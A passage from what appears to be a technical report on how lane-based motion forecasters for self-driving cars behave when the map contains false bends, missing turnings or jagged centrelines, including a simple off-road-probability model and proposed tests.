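But these additions can bring back the original weakness. A free path that extends the past motion leaves the road at an added bend, which raises ORP by that path's probability. At 2% the increase hardly matters, but at 27% it would undo much of the repair. The classifier or scoring network that sets this probability was trained on ordinary roads and may behave differently on an added bend. A scene attack on GoalNet, PBP or PiH would show whether it does, but none appears to have been published.

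### Following a wrong map

The construction that keeps a forecast on a real bend should also make it follow a false one. In the earlier example of a false left bend on a straight road, a forecaster that extends the car's past motion is correct because it doesn't use the map. A wrapped forecaster that predicts an offset of zero follows the false bend and ends 8.2 m from the car. The boundary model is even more constrained, because both edges of its corridor turn left.

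The scene attack gives indirect evidence of how the repaired forecaster would handle a false bend, because without other traffic in the scene, a forecaster predicts the same paths whether the bend is real or false. On smooth turns, the wrapped LaneGCN assigns 96.9% of its probability to paths that stay on the bent road, up from 61.8% before the repair. If the bend were false, many of those paths would be off the real road.

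Whether the repair is worthwhile then depends on how often the map is right. Suppose every path follows either the bend or the straight road, the forecaster gives probability $p$ to the bend, and a share $\epsilon$ of mapped bends are false. The average ORP is

$$(1-\epsilon)(1-p) + \epsilon p.$$

With 1% of bends false, this figure is 38% for the original LaneGCN and 4% for the wrapped one. The two figures are equal when half the bends are false. Ordinary map ageing is unlikely to make anywhere near that many bends false, so following the map is the better policy on this measure. This conclusion does not extend to an intruder who tampers with the map at a chosen place.

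Maps built from the car's own sensors create the opposite problem when they leave out a turning, as MapTR did for 31 of 100 asymmetric roads. A lane-tied forecaster then has no candidate path into the turning, and the boundary model's corridor goes straight past it.

A jagged centreline in the map could do much more damage to a Frenet forecast than a shifted one. If the map places the whole lane 1 m too far left, the car appears to be driving 1 m right of centre, and a forecast that keeps this offset is exactly right. With the 45° zigzag described earlier, the mapped lane is about 1.4 times as long as the real one. If the network predicts from the car's speed that it will go 27 m along the lane, the converted path ends only 19 m ahead. Smoothing the centreline before the conversion would prevent most of this shortening, as the boundary model's smoothing step probably does.

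No published experiment appears to have given any of these road-tied forecasters a map with false geometry. *Uncertainty Matters* argues that a false map can mislead even a forecaster that correctly expects a car to follow its lane. If the map builder adds a sharp turn that doesn't exist, the forecaster makes a confident but wrong prediction. The paper doesn't test this on a forecaster with a constrained output.

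In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues randomly deleted up to 10% of the map points around the true path and tested PiH, PRIME and DenseTNT without retraining them. PRIME generates its paths along lanes, and DenseTNT chooses end points from the map. Their errors grew to several times their original size, while PiH's rose by only 20 to 30%, which the researchers credit to its free paths. This shows that dependence on lanes can greatly increase errors when the map has gaps, and that free paths can limit the increase. A false bend might be harder to handle, since it leaves the forecaster with a plausible lane to follow and no sign that anything is missing.

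A direct test would need little new work. A tester could run the wrapped forecaster on the altered scenes and score its predictions against the original road and the original future, with that future slowed by the same factor as the history. The surrounding traffic should stay in its original position. Running the test again without that traffic would show whether the forecaster uses other vehicles to detect the false bend.

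Traffic could also help correct the map over time. *What-If Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), which introduced WIMP, proposes comparing lane-based forecasts with the paths that vehicles take. Repeated disagreement at one place suggests that the mapped lane is wrong. The software could then give that lane less weight by lowering the probability that the wrapper already assigns to its centreline. This requires enough vehicles to pass first, so it would not help the earliest forecasts after a map goes wrong.
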